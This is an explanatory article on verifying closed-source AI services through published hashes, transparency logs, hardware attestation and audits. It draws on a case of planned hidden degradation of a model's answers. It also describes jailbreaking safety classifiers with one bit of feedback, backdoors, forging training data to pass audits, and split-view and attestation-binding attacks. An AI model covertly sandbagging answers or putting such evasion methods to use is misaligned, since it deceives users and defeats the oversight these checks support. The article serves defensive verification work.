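# Verifying closed-source AI systems through published hashes, attestation and third-party audits

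## What outsiders cannot see in a closed AI system

A closed-source AI system is an AI service whose weights, serving code or both are not public. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it turns input into output. The serving code is the software that receives requests, applies prompts and filters, runs the model and returns answers. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini are all closed. Users see only what they typed and what came back, so they have to trust the provider about which model answered, what the provider changed along the way and who can read the conversation afterwards.

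Outsiders can check a provider's claims without making it publish everything. The provider can publish hashes of its code, the hardware can sign a record of the software it has loaded, and outside auditors can inspect the system. Each method covers only part of a service, so it helps to know first what a service consists of.

### The path of a request

Suppose a programmer asks a commercial chatbot to find the bug in some code. The request travels encrypted to a gateway, a server that decrypts it, checks the account and passes the text to a machine with spare capacity. The text is therefore readable before it reaches a model. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, an account of the company's cloud AI service, gives the example of a gateway that ends up recording thousands of requests during troubleshooting.

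The request then passes through an input filter, usually a classifier, which is a separate model that sorts requests into acceptable and suspicious ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the safety document released with the model in June, describes a two-stage cybersecurity filter. A small detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. A second language model checks whatever the probe flags, and the filter uses both verdicts to determine whether to block the conversation. Part of this "input" filter therefore operates inside the main model, where users cannot observe it.

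The serving code also places a system prompt before the user's text. This prompt contains standing instructions from the provider or the business that built the application, and users often never see it. It can change the model's behaviour considerably while the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models reports that safety instructions in the system prompt improved Claude Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests when the company tested it on its own website. In June, Anthropic had also changed the system prompt after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The changes largely resolved the problem, and Anthropic postponed fixing it through training until later models.

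The model then generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the serving code picks one according to the sampling settings. At a low "temperature", the code nearly always picks the most likely token. Raising the temperature makes it pick less likely tokens more often, so the same question can get a different answer each time.

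An output filter may check the answer before it reaches the user, and block it or hand the request to another model. Copies of the prompt and answer go into logs, where automated systems, and sometimes staff, look for misuse. Anthropic keeps both for at least 30 days by default for Fable 5 and its successors, according to its support page *Covered Models*. During an outage, administrators can usually log in to live servers with wide privileges, and Apple's engineers point out that someone backing up a machine could copy users' data by accident.

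### What providers keep secret, and why

The most obvious reason for secrecy is commercial. The weights are the expensive part of the product, and anyone with a copy could run the model without paying the provider. Providers also often treat the details of their serving software as proprietary.

Security is a second reason, and for the weights it overlaps with safety, because anyone who stole them would get the model without its filters. Anthropic concedes in the Fable 5 card that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unfiltered biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights.

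A further reason to keep filters secret, and one that is harder to dismiss as self-interest, is that attackers can evade a filter more easily once they know how it responds. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a critical essay that tries to reconstruct Anthropic's reasons fairly, cites boundary-point jailbreaking, a method published by the UK AI Security Institute. The method evolves prompts step by step, using only whether the classifier flagged each attempt. If one bit of feedback per attempt is enough to find a way round a filter, publishing the whole filter would presumably make the search much easier. This argument against publication has much less force against showing filters to an auditor who keeps the details confidential.

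Disclosure alone would not solve the user's problem. Apple's engineers observe that even when a service is built entirely from open-source software, users' devices have had no widely deployed way to confirm that it is running that software unmodified.

### Three kinds of claim

A user may want to check three kinds of claims, and evidence that settles a claim of one kind can be useless for another.

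An identity claim is a claim that a particular model and particular code produced an answer. A model's name is poor evidence for this. Anthropic sells Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two products with the same weights but different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. In about a fifth of Fable 5's trials, a safety filter intervened and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, finished the task. A customer who had confirmed Fable 5's weights would still not have known which model produced a given answer.

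A data-handling claim is that the provider stores nothing, or that nobody reads what it stores. The usual promise is zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider agrees not to keep prompts and responses after it has processed a request. By itself, ZDR is a contract term, with no mechanism that an outsider can inspect. In August 2026 OpenAI was testing a system meant to spot misuse across related requests while preserving ZDR. The system would send the company a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A customer would want to know exactly what that signal contains, since it would still leave the sealed process.

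Behaviour claims concern what the system does with the text. The provider claims that the system has no hidden steering towards a product or opinion, and no hidden trigger, meaning an input that switches it into different conduct. These claims can be false without the provider's knowledge. Anthropic writes in the Fable 5 card that it cannot fully rule out backdoors that third parties plant by tampering with training data.

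Anthropic's current terms show that verifying how a provider handles data is separate from verifying how it produces answers. By November 2026 the company was offering eligible customers zero data retention (ZDR) on Fable models for a limited time. The arrangement changes only how data is stored and reviewed, and real-time classifiers still screen all traffic. Even with perfect proof of deletion, a customer could not determine from that proof whether a classifier had altered an answer.

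### The tools in brief

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. If any bit of the file changes, so does the hash. A provider can therefore publish the hash of its code now and show the code to an auditor later. The auditor can then recompute the hash and compare it with the published one to check whether the code is the same.

Computers run a program compiled from the source code that people read. Compiling the same source twice often produces small differences, such as a timestamp, that give the two programs different hashes. A reproducible build removes those differences, so anyone who repeats the compilation gets an identical program with the same hash. Someone who has read the source can then compare hashes to check that the program in use was compiled from it.

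A transparency log is a public list of entries that a provider can add but cannot change or remove without detection. If every version of the serving code must appear in the log, the provider cannot secretly run a special version for one customer.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor or machine that the hardware isolates from the operator and other software. It is meant to prevent even an administrator with full control of the server from reading or altering what happens inside. Remote attestation lets a distant user check what software is loaded into the TEE. The hardware takes a hash of that software, called a measurement, and signs it, and the user's device compares it with the value it expects. In Apple's service, the device will not send a request to a server whose measurements are missing from the public log.

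In a third-party audit, people from an organization that is neither the provider nor its customer examine the service. They can learn things a hash doesn't show by interviewing staff, reading internal policies and asking what a filter is for. But they see the service only as it was when they visited.

### The Claude Fable case

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. In the launch announcement, Anthropic listed three areas in which classifiers would pass a request to the weaker Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). It promised to tell users whenever this happened.

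Page 13 of the 319-page system card described a fourth area of safeguards that the announcement had left out. It covered requests aimed at frontier AI development, such as building pipelines to train large models or designing chips for them. Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable would keep answering such requests, but less effectively, instead of handing them over to another model.

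The original passage named three methods. Prompt modification changes the instructions the model receives. A steering vector is a set of numbers that the serving code adds to the model's activations to push its output in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of extra or altered weights, which the provider can switch on for some requests. All three can leave the main weights file unchanged, so its hash could have been the same whether or not an answer was degraded. Anthropic estimated that the measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

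Protest began within hours. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Another complaint came from Ready (2026), a software developer who trains small models for a travel app. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* argues that if Claude gives bad advice on such work, there is no way to tell whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden policy had kicked in.

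Anthropic backed down the next day. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's statement explaining its original choice. Anthropic said that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said an invisible safeguard can be narrower, which allowed a quick launch with very few false positives. The company called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

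The claim about false positives deserves some suspicion, because secrecy removes the usual way of finding them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that users' complaints about visible refusals had helped Anthropic make earlier classifiers more precise, and that users can't complain about an intervention they don't know about. The essay also asks why Anthropic did not use silent safeguards against cyberattacks, where the danger seems greater, if silence protects so well.

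Anthropic has revised the system card on its site. The changelog entry for June 11 records that the safeguard was replaced, and the original passage can still be read where other people quoted it. In a later section, Anthropic still acknowledges that the first version "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and what looked like distress in the model. Anthropic tracked these effects partly by probing the model's internals, which no customer can do, and found no increase in them in the version it launched.

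The restriction remains, and Anthropic defends it partly on national security grounds, as Quiroz-Gutrierrez reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (2026). In the apps, a flagged request now goes to an Opus model and the user gets a notice. Programmers who use the API, the interface for software, get a refusal with a reason unless they have opted in to an automatic fallback, in which case the response records the fallback. One commenter on the essay had already seen the new notice while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning preprint. The commenter wrote that the work was good and that the switch would have been missed without the notice. This is a single anecdote, but one might expect a change of the entire model to be easier to spot than a slight weakening of the same one. The serving code produces the notice, so users still rely on Anthropic to show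 it every time.

### Forethought's argument about inference integrity

An inference-time intervention is a change a provider makes to a model's behaviour while serving it. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, by the research organisation Forethought, takes the Fable episode as proof that hidden inference-time interventions are technically feasible, and argues that they undercut much existing work on model specs. A model spec is a provider's public statement of how it trains its models to behave. Under Anthropic's version, the Claude constitution, Claude should help as well as it can or be open about falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". The degradation in the Fable episode plausibly conflicted with this, and Anthropic did not need to change the constitution to introduce it.

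The worry extends beyond AI research. A provider could train a model to be honest and then make it less honest whenever a classifier detected a sensitive question. It could also train a model to be impartial and then bias its answers towards a company or a government. Forethought thinks such changes would be far easier to hide than a change to the training target, because the provider can apply them to one political party or even one person, and can introduce and withdraw them quickly. Once the tools exist, governments could also press companies to use them, as they have pressed social media platforms to hide or promote certain kinds of speech.

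If 0.03% of requests set off the safeguard, which is Anthropic's own figure, someone drawing requests at random from ordinary traffic would need about 10,000 of them for a 95% chance of including at least one that did. They would then have to recognise the weaker answer as deliberate. A tester who guessed the topic would need far fewer requests, but would still lack an undegraded answer for comparison unless another account or product provided one.

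Users do notice broad declines, however. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) describes weeks of complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In April 2026 the company attributed the month-long decline to engineering missteps. Users had noticed the problem, but the explanation came from Anthropic.

The Fable case is limited evidence on this point, because Anthropic disclosed the mechanism on the day of release and critics learned of it by reading the card. Nobody had to find it from the model's answers, so the case does not show how long that would have taken. It is also not evidence that any provider is running an undisclosed intervention now.

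Forethought proposes that companies pledge not to use undisclosed, conditional interventions that degrade or alter answers. Employees who found a breach could then reasonably blow the whistle, as they could over a breach of a model spec. The pledge would also need to specify how prominently companies must disclose any such interventions they do use. The Fable safeguard was disclosed, so a pledge that only banned undisclosed measures would have permitted it.

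The other proposal is to replace or supplement model specs with "system specs", which would describe how the whole deployed system behaves, including its filters and prompts. A company could get much the same effect by declaring that its existing spec binds every deployment as well as the model. Forethought thinks such voluntary measures would give rather weak protection, about as much as model specs do today, and wants third-party verification to replace them. Until then, outsiders would rely heavily on whistleblowers, but only a few staff might know about an intervention aimed at a small number of users.

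## What a published hash proves and what a public log adds

An outside verifier first has to establish which system it is verifying. A model's name is not enough, because providers change prompts, filters and serving software behind the same name. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, examined the most detailed label they could find, a "system fingerprint" that OpenAI attaches to its responses. They collected 69,600 observations of six model names over two months. None of the names referred to a stable enough configuration, not even the dated snapshots, which are supposed to stay fixed. In ordinary software, hashes can identify the exact file. A firmware audit can give the hash of the file the auditors examined, and anyone with a copy can check whether it is the same file.

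### Hashes and commitments

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits whether the input is a one-line prompt or two terabytes of weights. Finding two files with the same hash should be infeasible, and so should working back from a hash to a file that produces it. Files with matching hashes must exist, since there are more possible files than hashes, but finding a pair for SHA-256 by brute force would take about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts.

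A commitment is a published value that ties its publisher to content it has not yet shown. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) writes it as Commit(m; ρ), where m is the content and ρ is a random number. A sound commitment is binding, so the publisher cannot later pass off different content as the original. It is also hiding, so nobody can learn anything about the content from the commitment alone. A plain hash is binding, but it hides only content that nobody can guess.

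System prompts are often guessable. Suppose a rival suspects that a chatbot's hidden prompt is a well-known template plus the line "Recommend products from" and a company name. With a list of a million companies, the rival can hash a million candidate prompts on a laptop in about a second and look for one that matches the published hash. The provider can't slow the search or detect it. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes the same problem in a public directory of encryption keys, where hashing users' email addresses would still have let attackers test guesses offline.

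The remedy is a salt, a random string r that the provider generates and keeps secret. The provider publishes

c = H(r || m),

where H is the hash function and || means joining two strings end to end. With a 256-bit salt, the rival would have to try up to 2<sup>256</sup> salts for each candidate prompt. To open the commitment, the provider gives an inspector both r and m, and the inspector recomputes c. The salt needs a fixed length, or the provider could later move the boundary between salt and prompt and present a different prompt with the same hash. Each commitment also needs a fresh salt, because an inspector who learned a reused one could test guesses about the provider's other prompts.

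Salting matters less for model weights, because nobody can guess billions of them. But an unsalted hash still lets anyone who already has a file check whether it matches. A customer could use this to confirm that a supposedly proprietary model is a freely downloadable one under a new name, which the provider might not want revealed.

### Publishing the hash of secret code

Publishing a hash of undisclosed code commits the provider to that version of the code as of the publication date, so an inspector can hold the provider to it in a later dispute. The hash can also help the provider, for example if it needs to prove that a filter existed before an incident. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposed auditing scheme, the provider first publishes a hash commitment to its full-precision model when it deploys the model, and keeps the weights confidential.

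A public log also prevents the provider from quietly revising its history. The provider must keep the exact file and salt for as long as anyone may ask for them. Valsorda points out that outsiders could not distinguish losing an original record from refusing to hand over a malicious one. Depositing a copy with an escrow agent would reduce that risk, but would create another place from which someone could steal the code. Competitors can also see from each new hash that something has changed, though a provider could hide its release schedule by publishing a freshly salted commitment at regular intervals, whether or not the code had changed.

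A hash on a provider's own website is weak evidence of when it was published, because the provider can replace it. The provider could also publish five hashes and later reveal the data behind whichever one suited it. An inspector therefore needs a complete list of the published hashes and a record of which one applied to which service at what time.

A published hash does not show what the code does. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, notes that even people with access to a model's weights have no generally effective way to detect backdoors planted during training. Someone who has only a hash of the weights has less to examine. The hash also does not show which code is running, because a provider could publish the hash of a clean version and serve another. Ruling that out takes further evidence, such as remote attestation.

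The order in which a provider commits to a model and sees the test data also matters, as Luck and colleagues showed. They studied audits that use zero-knowledge proofs, which let a provider prove a statement about a model without revealing it. These audits are vulnerable if the provider sees the auditor's test data before committing to a model. A dishonest provider can then forge training data so that a model trained on it does well on the known test and badly elsewhere. One such model passed an audit requiring 99% accuracy but scored about 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution, even though the commitment worked as designed and the audited model was the one in use. Luck and colleagues judged six of nine published schemes at least partly vulnerable, in several cases because the papers left the procedure vague and suggested public test sets. They recommend testing on data independent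 of the model and its training data, which in practice means making the provider commit before it can see the test data.

### Linking readable source to the hash

The published hash is normally computed from the compiled program, so an inspector who has read the source needs a reproducible build to confirm that the program was built from that source. Without one, the inspector's hash will usually differ from the published one, and the inspector can't tell from the mismatch alone whether a timestamp or a backdoor caused it.

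To make a build reproducible, the provider specifies the exact compiler and library versions, fixes the order in which the compiler processes files, and strips out dates and folder names. The inspector then repeats the build on a machine the provider doesn't control, because the provider could otherwise substitute the expected output.

Anyone can read open-source code and repeat the build, so others can catch one inspector's error or lie. When the source is closed and the provider hashes only the binary, outsiders can do neither. The hash lets them tell that the program changed, but not how, and for a hosted service they don't even have the binary to examine. A provider could still show its source to an inspector in confidence, and the inspector could sign a public statement that this source compiles to that hash. Everyone else would then rely on the inspector's competence and honesty. Even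 this arrangement is weak without a reproducible build, because the inspector may have read clean source unrelated to the running program. British reviewers of Huawei's source code struggled with this problem.

Weights have no practical equivalent of a reproducible build. In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) compare the training code to source code, the training data to a program's dependencies and the training run to the build. Nobody is going to repeat a frontier training run to check a hash, and even if someone did, small differences in the order of arithmetic could change the result. Cryptographic proofs of correct training exist, but Meiklejohn and colleagues found none that had scaled to large models with reasonable proof sizes and running times. A hash of the weights therefore identifies the trained model but doesn't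 show what went into training it.

### A list that can only grow

A transparency log gives an inspector the complete list of commitments they need. It is usually built as a Merkle tree. The operator hashes each entry, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating the pairing and hashing until a single hash, the root, remains. For four entries with hashes A, B, C and D, the root is H(H(A || B) || H(C || D)). Altering any entry changes its hash and every hash above it, including the root. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries, producing a snapshot called a checkpoint.

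*RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives the exact rules for Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to identify themselves to browsers. A log puts a byte of value 0 before each entry it hashes and a byte of value 1 before each pair of hashes it combines. This stops an operator from passing off a hash inside the tree as an entry.

An inclusion proof lets a user check that an entry is in the log without downloading the whole log. To check the third of the four entries, a user hashes it to get C and receives two values from the operator, D and H(A || B). The user hashes C and D together, hashes H(A || B) together with the result, and compares the answer with the signed root. The proof contains one hash for each level of the tree. A log of 1,048,576 (2<sup>20</sup>) entries has 20 levels, so the proof is 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or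 640 bytes. Downloading the hash of every entry would take about 33.6 million bytes. If the log doubles, the proof grows by only 32 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains every entry of an older one, unchanged and in the same order. If the four-entry log grows to seven entries, the old root becomes the hash of the new tree's left half, so the operator only needs to supply the hash of the right half, which covers entries five to seven. A user who combines the two hashes and gets the new root knows that the first four entries are intact. Other sizes can require more hashes, but never more than ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 for a log of n entries. For the log of 1,048,576 entries, that limit is 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

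Software can check inclusion proofs automatically. The download tool for the programming language Go verifies one for every module it fetches, and Apple's devices make a similar check before they send a request to its private AI service. If customers' software required such a check, an AI provider could not give one customer a special build without logging it.

Someone has to monitor a public log's entries, and Valsorda considers a log useless otherwise. For open-source software, a monitor can rebuild each version and read what changed. A log of closed code would contain only commitments that don't reveal the code. Outsiders could count the versions and notice one that the provider never announced, but they couldn't tell a build aimed at one customer from a routine bug fix. An auditor with confidential access could, if the terms of the audit allowed opening every entry. An inclusion proof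 also doesn't show that an entry is the latest, so a provider could return to an old version with a known flaw and still pass the check.

### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest operator can evade these checks by keeping two logs, showing the customer one that includes the special build and the monitors one that doesn't. Both trees are well formed and every proof is valid. Laurie and colleagues concede that this attack, called a split view, defeats the auditing in their specification. Users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

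Witnesses are the main defense against a log operator showing different users different versions of the log. A witness is a service, run by someone other than the operator, that remembers the last checkpoint it saw from each log. When the operator wants a signature on a new checkpoint, it sends a consistency proof, and the witness signs only if the proof shows that the new log extends the old one. Once an honest witness has signed a checkpoint from one version, it will not sign a checkpoint from the other, because no valid consistency proof connects them. Users' software accepts only checkpoints with enough witness signatures.

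Witness signatures prevent a split view only if the groups that sign each version of the log share an honest witness. Valsorda's directory requires two witnesses out of three. Any two such pairs share at least one witness, so the operator cannot get both versions signed if that witness is honest. A rule of three out of ten would allow two groups with no overlap, so Valsorda would occasionally give monitors signatures from at least eight of the ten, which must overlap with any group of three. The overlap may be a single witness, so an operator that corrupted the right one could still split the view. Stricter thresholds tolerate more bad witnesses.

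A witness stores very little and never reads the log's entries, so it takes few resources to run, but it will also sign a log full of malicious software. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* makes this point about firmware logs, where separate monitors have to judge whether the firmware is legitimate.

The technology seems ready enough. Valsorda added the log, the privacy protections and the witnesses to the directory in fewer than 500 lines of code, and the witnesses delay each new checkpoint by less than a second. Independent witnesses are scarcer. Transparency.dev counted 15 purpose-built devices held by custodians, but a single team, TrustFabric at Google, operates the network and stakes its reputation on it. Transparency.dev's page about Google's newer witnesses lists a staging service as running and the production service as still in preparation. IPng's *Certificate Transparency*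 page describes a similar situation at another operator. Demand for witnesses may grow if browsers adopt IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft standard that would build logging and outside signatures into web certificates.

### Signing AI models

The AI industry already uses some of these methods for downloadable models. Sigstore is a set of free tools for signing software without having to protect a secret key for years. A publisher logs in through an existing account, such as a Google or Microsoft account, and receives a certificate that ties a temporary key to that account. The certificate is typically valid for about ten minutes. The publisher signs the model's hash with the key and sends the signature to Rekor, Sigstore's public log. Rekor returns an inclusion proof, which the publisher distributes with the model.

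Large models take a while to hash. Meiklejohn and colleagues split big files into one-gigabyte chunks, hashed each chunk separately and then hashed the list of results. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, they hashed and signed the 30-gigabyte Llama-3.1-8B in about 1.5 seconds. The 2.3-terabyte Llama-3.1-405B took 32 minutes, nearly all of it spent on hashing, which was limited by disk speed. That is a small delay for a company that releases a few large models a year. Once a user has hashed the model, checking the signature adds about six milliseconds.

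Earlier signing schemes had little success. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, let publishers sign uploads with keys they managed themselves, but fewer than 2% of models used the feature, according to studies cited by Meiklejohn and colleagues. More recent efforts make signing automatic. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Each signature covers a manifest, a list of the hashes of all the model's files, so users can detect a swapped configuration file even if the weights are unchanged. The instructions have users check the signature against NVIDIA's certificate but don't include checking a public log. Following them confirms that NVIDIA signed the model, but not that everyone else received the same one. Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has tried signing each upload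 automatically and logging it publicly, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025).

Some claims about model signing have overstated what the technology can do. When Google (2025) launched the first stable version of its signing library, it wrote that public logging ensures "split-view attacks are not possible". A log alone cannot rule out these attacks. Outside witnesses were already following Sigstore's log, but *Rekor v2 GA*, Sigstore's announcement of a redesigned log later that year, still listed built-in witnessing as coming "soon". The software that verifies signatures can also fail. Debian's *CVE-2026-22703* describes a flaw in Cosign, Sigstore's signing tool, that let an attacker with a stolen key attach an unrelated log entry to a malicious file and pass verification. A victim watching the log for misuse of the key would have found no entry for that file. Versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4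 fixed the flaw.

Published hashes and public logs protect someone who receives a file, but a customer of a closed service never gets the weights and so has nothing to hash. Meiklejohn and colleagues also stress that a signature by itself gives users no information about what a model does or how its developer made it.

### The missing bill of materials

A software bill of materials lists a program's components, often with a version number and hash for each, so when researchers find a flaw in a library, users can check whether their software includes that library. Frontier AI releases have no equivalent. A system card reports tests of a named model, but customers have no hash to check whether the system answering them is the one that was tested. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and withdrew it within four days. The model's name stayed the same.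 As Ristea and Mavroudis observe, researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier could not know whether their results still applied. Outsiders can't rebuild closed software such as Windows from source either, but they can at least hash the copy on their own computer.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes to fill the gap by having developers sign statements about a model's training data, code and security scans, and bind those statements to the hash of the model file. An automatic gate would check the statements before a company used the model, and would quarantine models without adequate evidence. The paper describes a design and a plan for evaluating it, but does not yet report results. Another proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, presents a proof of concept for a bill of materials backed by secure hardware.

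A list of hashes covering only the weights would omit much of a hosted service's configuration. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, so both would have the same entry. Ristea and Mavroudis also count system prompts, retrieval tools, misuse classifiers, sampling settings, hardware and serving software as parts of the configuration. If Anthropic had published a salted hash for each of these components, the entry covering Fable's hidden safeguard would have changed when the company replaced that safeguard in June 2026. Outsiders would have seen that a component had changed without learning what it did, and an auditor would have known which file to request. But the provider decides what to list, and if it omits a component, the remaining hashes still match. Detecting the omission requires a record of everything the machine loaded, made by the machine itself.

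## How remote attestation works and how it has been broken

*Attestation with Constrained Relying Party* (2023) describes remote attestation as an exchange in which a remote client sends a challenge, the machine returns signed evidence, and a verifier compares the measurements in that evidence with trusted reference values. The details vary between chips. Meta's white paper on Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp, documents a complete version built on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs, which do most of an AI model's arithmetic.

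### Measuring the software

A server starts in stages, and each stage loads the next. A small program fixed in the processor runs first, then firmware that sets up memory and devices, then the kernel (the core of the operating system), and finally the applications. Cloud servers also run a hypervisor, which divides one machine into several virtual machines and can normally read all their memory.

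A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a TEE that holds a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor can't access. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. Intel's older SGX protects single applications.

During a measured boot, the hardware hashes each component and adds the hash to a protected register, as *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains. If the register holds r and the next component is x, the new value is

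r′ = H(r || H(x)).

Software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice. Changing, skipping or reordering a component therefore produces a different final measurement.

On AMD's chips, a separate security processor inside the chip hashes the CVM's starting memory to produce a single launch digest. This memory includes the CVM's firmware, kernel, startup settings and a small initial file system. The initial file system contains the expected hash of the main file system and checks the main file system against it before loading it. Software in the main file system then checks each program that arrives later. In Meta's design, models and prompts also load only after a check against a transparency log, and the evidence includes the log's proofs. One short digest can therefore cover a lot of software, as long as every layer checks the next.

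The client learns nothing about software outside this chain. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes how two different programs on the same machine in the company's own hosting system had identical attestations because both had started after launch. The company had to add a separate way of identifying each program. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) advises developers never to trust unmeasured data, after an audit found that services can fail in this way.

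### The challenge, the report and the key

The client begins by sending a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. Without one, an operator could save a good report, change the software, and keep presenting the old report.

The software inside the CVM then generates a new pair of keys for the connection. It hashes the public key, K, and also hashes a bundle, B, which contains the nonce, the chip's certificates and the log proofs. It passes both hashes to the security processor, which places them in a field reserved for the software's own data. The report then contains

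(launch digest, firmware versions, settings, H(K), H(B)),

and the security processor signs all of it with a key that is unique to the chip.

AMD derives that key from a secret fused into the chip and the version numbers of the chip's firmware, so a chip running old firmware can't sign with the new version's key. AMD signs a certificate for the chip's key with a second key, and signs that second key with its root key. The client has the root key built in, so it can check these signatures to confirm that AMD certified an unfamiliar chip's key.

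The report includes a hash of the public key K because a valid report alone proves only that some machine loaded the approved software. The client might be talking to a different machine that has a copy of the report. If the confidential virtual machine (CVM) generated the key pair and never released the private key, only that CVM can complete a connection under K.

### The GPU's own evidence

The CPU's memory encryption doesn't cover a GPU's cores and memory, so NVIDIA's H100 has a separate attestation system. The chip measures its firmware as it starts and signs a report of the measurements with a key whose certificate traces back to NVIDIA.

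In Meta's design, the CVM checks this report on the client's behalf. It compares the GPU's measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes and requires particular firmware versions. If any check fails, the CVM shuts down. Otherwise, the NVIDIA driver inside the CVM sets up an encrypted channel to the GPU, so the hypervisor sees only ciphertext passing between the CPU and GPU.

A valid CPU report and a valid GPU report don't prove that the two chips are working together. An operator could show a CPU report from one server and a GPU report from another, then send the decrypted prompts to a third GPU with its protections switched off. The CVM rules this out if it checks the GPU itself and encrypts the link to it. The client can trust that check because it has verified the CVM's software through the CPU report, so the GPU evidence is no more reliable than the CPU evidence.

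The GPUs have gaps too. The H100's main memory is not encrypted, and Meta relies on the chip's packaging and the speed of the memory interface to deter tapping. When a model is spread over several GPUs of this generation, data also crosses the links between them unencrypted. Meta relies partly on the lack of commercial equipment that could read those links, and is evaluating newer hardware that encrypts them.

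### A client's checks, worked through

Suppose a phone app uses a remote model to summarise a medical letter. The app already contains AMD's root key, the oldest firmware version it will accept, and the public key of the log that lists approved software.

1. The app sends a fresh nonce and no part of the letter.
2. The server returns a certificate containing K, together with the signed report, the bundle and AMD's certificates.
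3. The app follows the certificates from the chip's key to AMD's root key, confirms that AMD has revoked none of them, and checks the chip's signature on the report.
4. It checks that the firmware is recent enough and that the settings are allowed, for example that debugging is off.
5. It looks for the launch digest, which begins 7c1e, among the approved values, and checks the log proofs for everything loaded later.
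6. It hashes K and the bundle itself, compares the results with the two hashes in the report, and confirms that the bundle contains its nonce.
7. It completes the encrypted connection under K and sends the letter.

Suppose an engineer adds a startup setting that makes the server write every request to disk. The security processor includes this setting in its hash, so the digest now begins e09b. The chip is genuine, its signature is valid and the nonce is fresh, but the digest matches no approved value, so the app closes the connection before sending the letter. If the app had only logged a warning and continued, the server would have written the letter to disk.

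*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) reduces the procedure to three checks, on the signature chain, the measurement and the nonce. These would catch the engineer's change, but they don't include comparing K with the report, the step that later failed in several products.

A successful check also covers only one CVM. As Gloria Z points out, the same hypervisor can start a second CVM with different software alongside it. That matters little to the owner of the letter, but an auditor who wants to know what a whole data centre is doing would need evidence from every machine and a way to show that none were missing.

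### What the client still has to trust

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must be sound for the guarantee to hold. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, describes the aim of confidential computing as shrinking this base to the hardware and the software inside the TEE, so that it excludes the operator's hypervisor and host operating system. What remains is still considerable:

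- The chip maker has to have designed and built the isolation correctly. Outsiders can inspect very little of this work.
- The chip maker also has to protect its signing keys. Anyone who holds a chip's key, or who can certify a new one, can produce valid reports for software that never ran, without owning the chip.
- The firmware has to measure honestly and enforce the isolation. When researchers find a flaw in it, clients have to stop accepting the old version.
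- The measured software has to do what its reviewers think it does, including checking the GPU and everything loaded after launch.
- The client's own code has to make every check and stop when one fails.

Errors in the check that ties attestation evidence to the machine at the other end of the connection are easy to overlook. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists an August 2026 advisory from Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI workloads. Its software could accept AMD evidence in which the field meant to hold the binding data was empty. Such evidence can be genuine without coming from the machine the user is connected to. Another problem arises when the provider also writes the app, because the user then relies on the provider's code to check the provider's server.

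### Attacks on the memory bus

A processor keeps most of its data in separate memory modules, and a TEE encrypts whatever it sends to them. The encryption has to be fast and cover a lot of memory, so chip makers left out two protections. The encryption is deterministic, so writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. It also doesn't guarantee freshness, so the processor can't detect when it is reading an old copy of the data. Three groups of attacks published in 2025 exploited the memory bus, the wiring between processor and modules. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the two.

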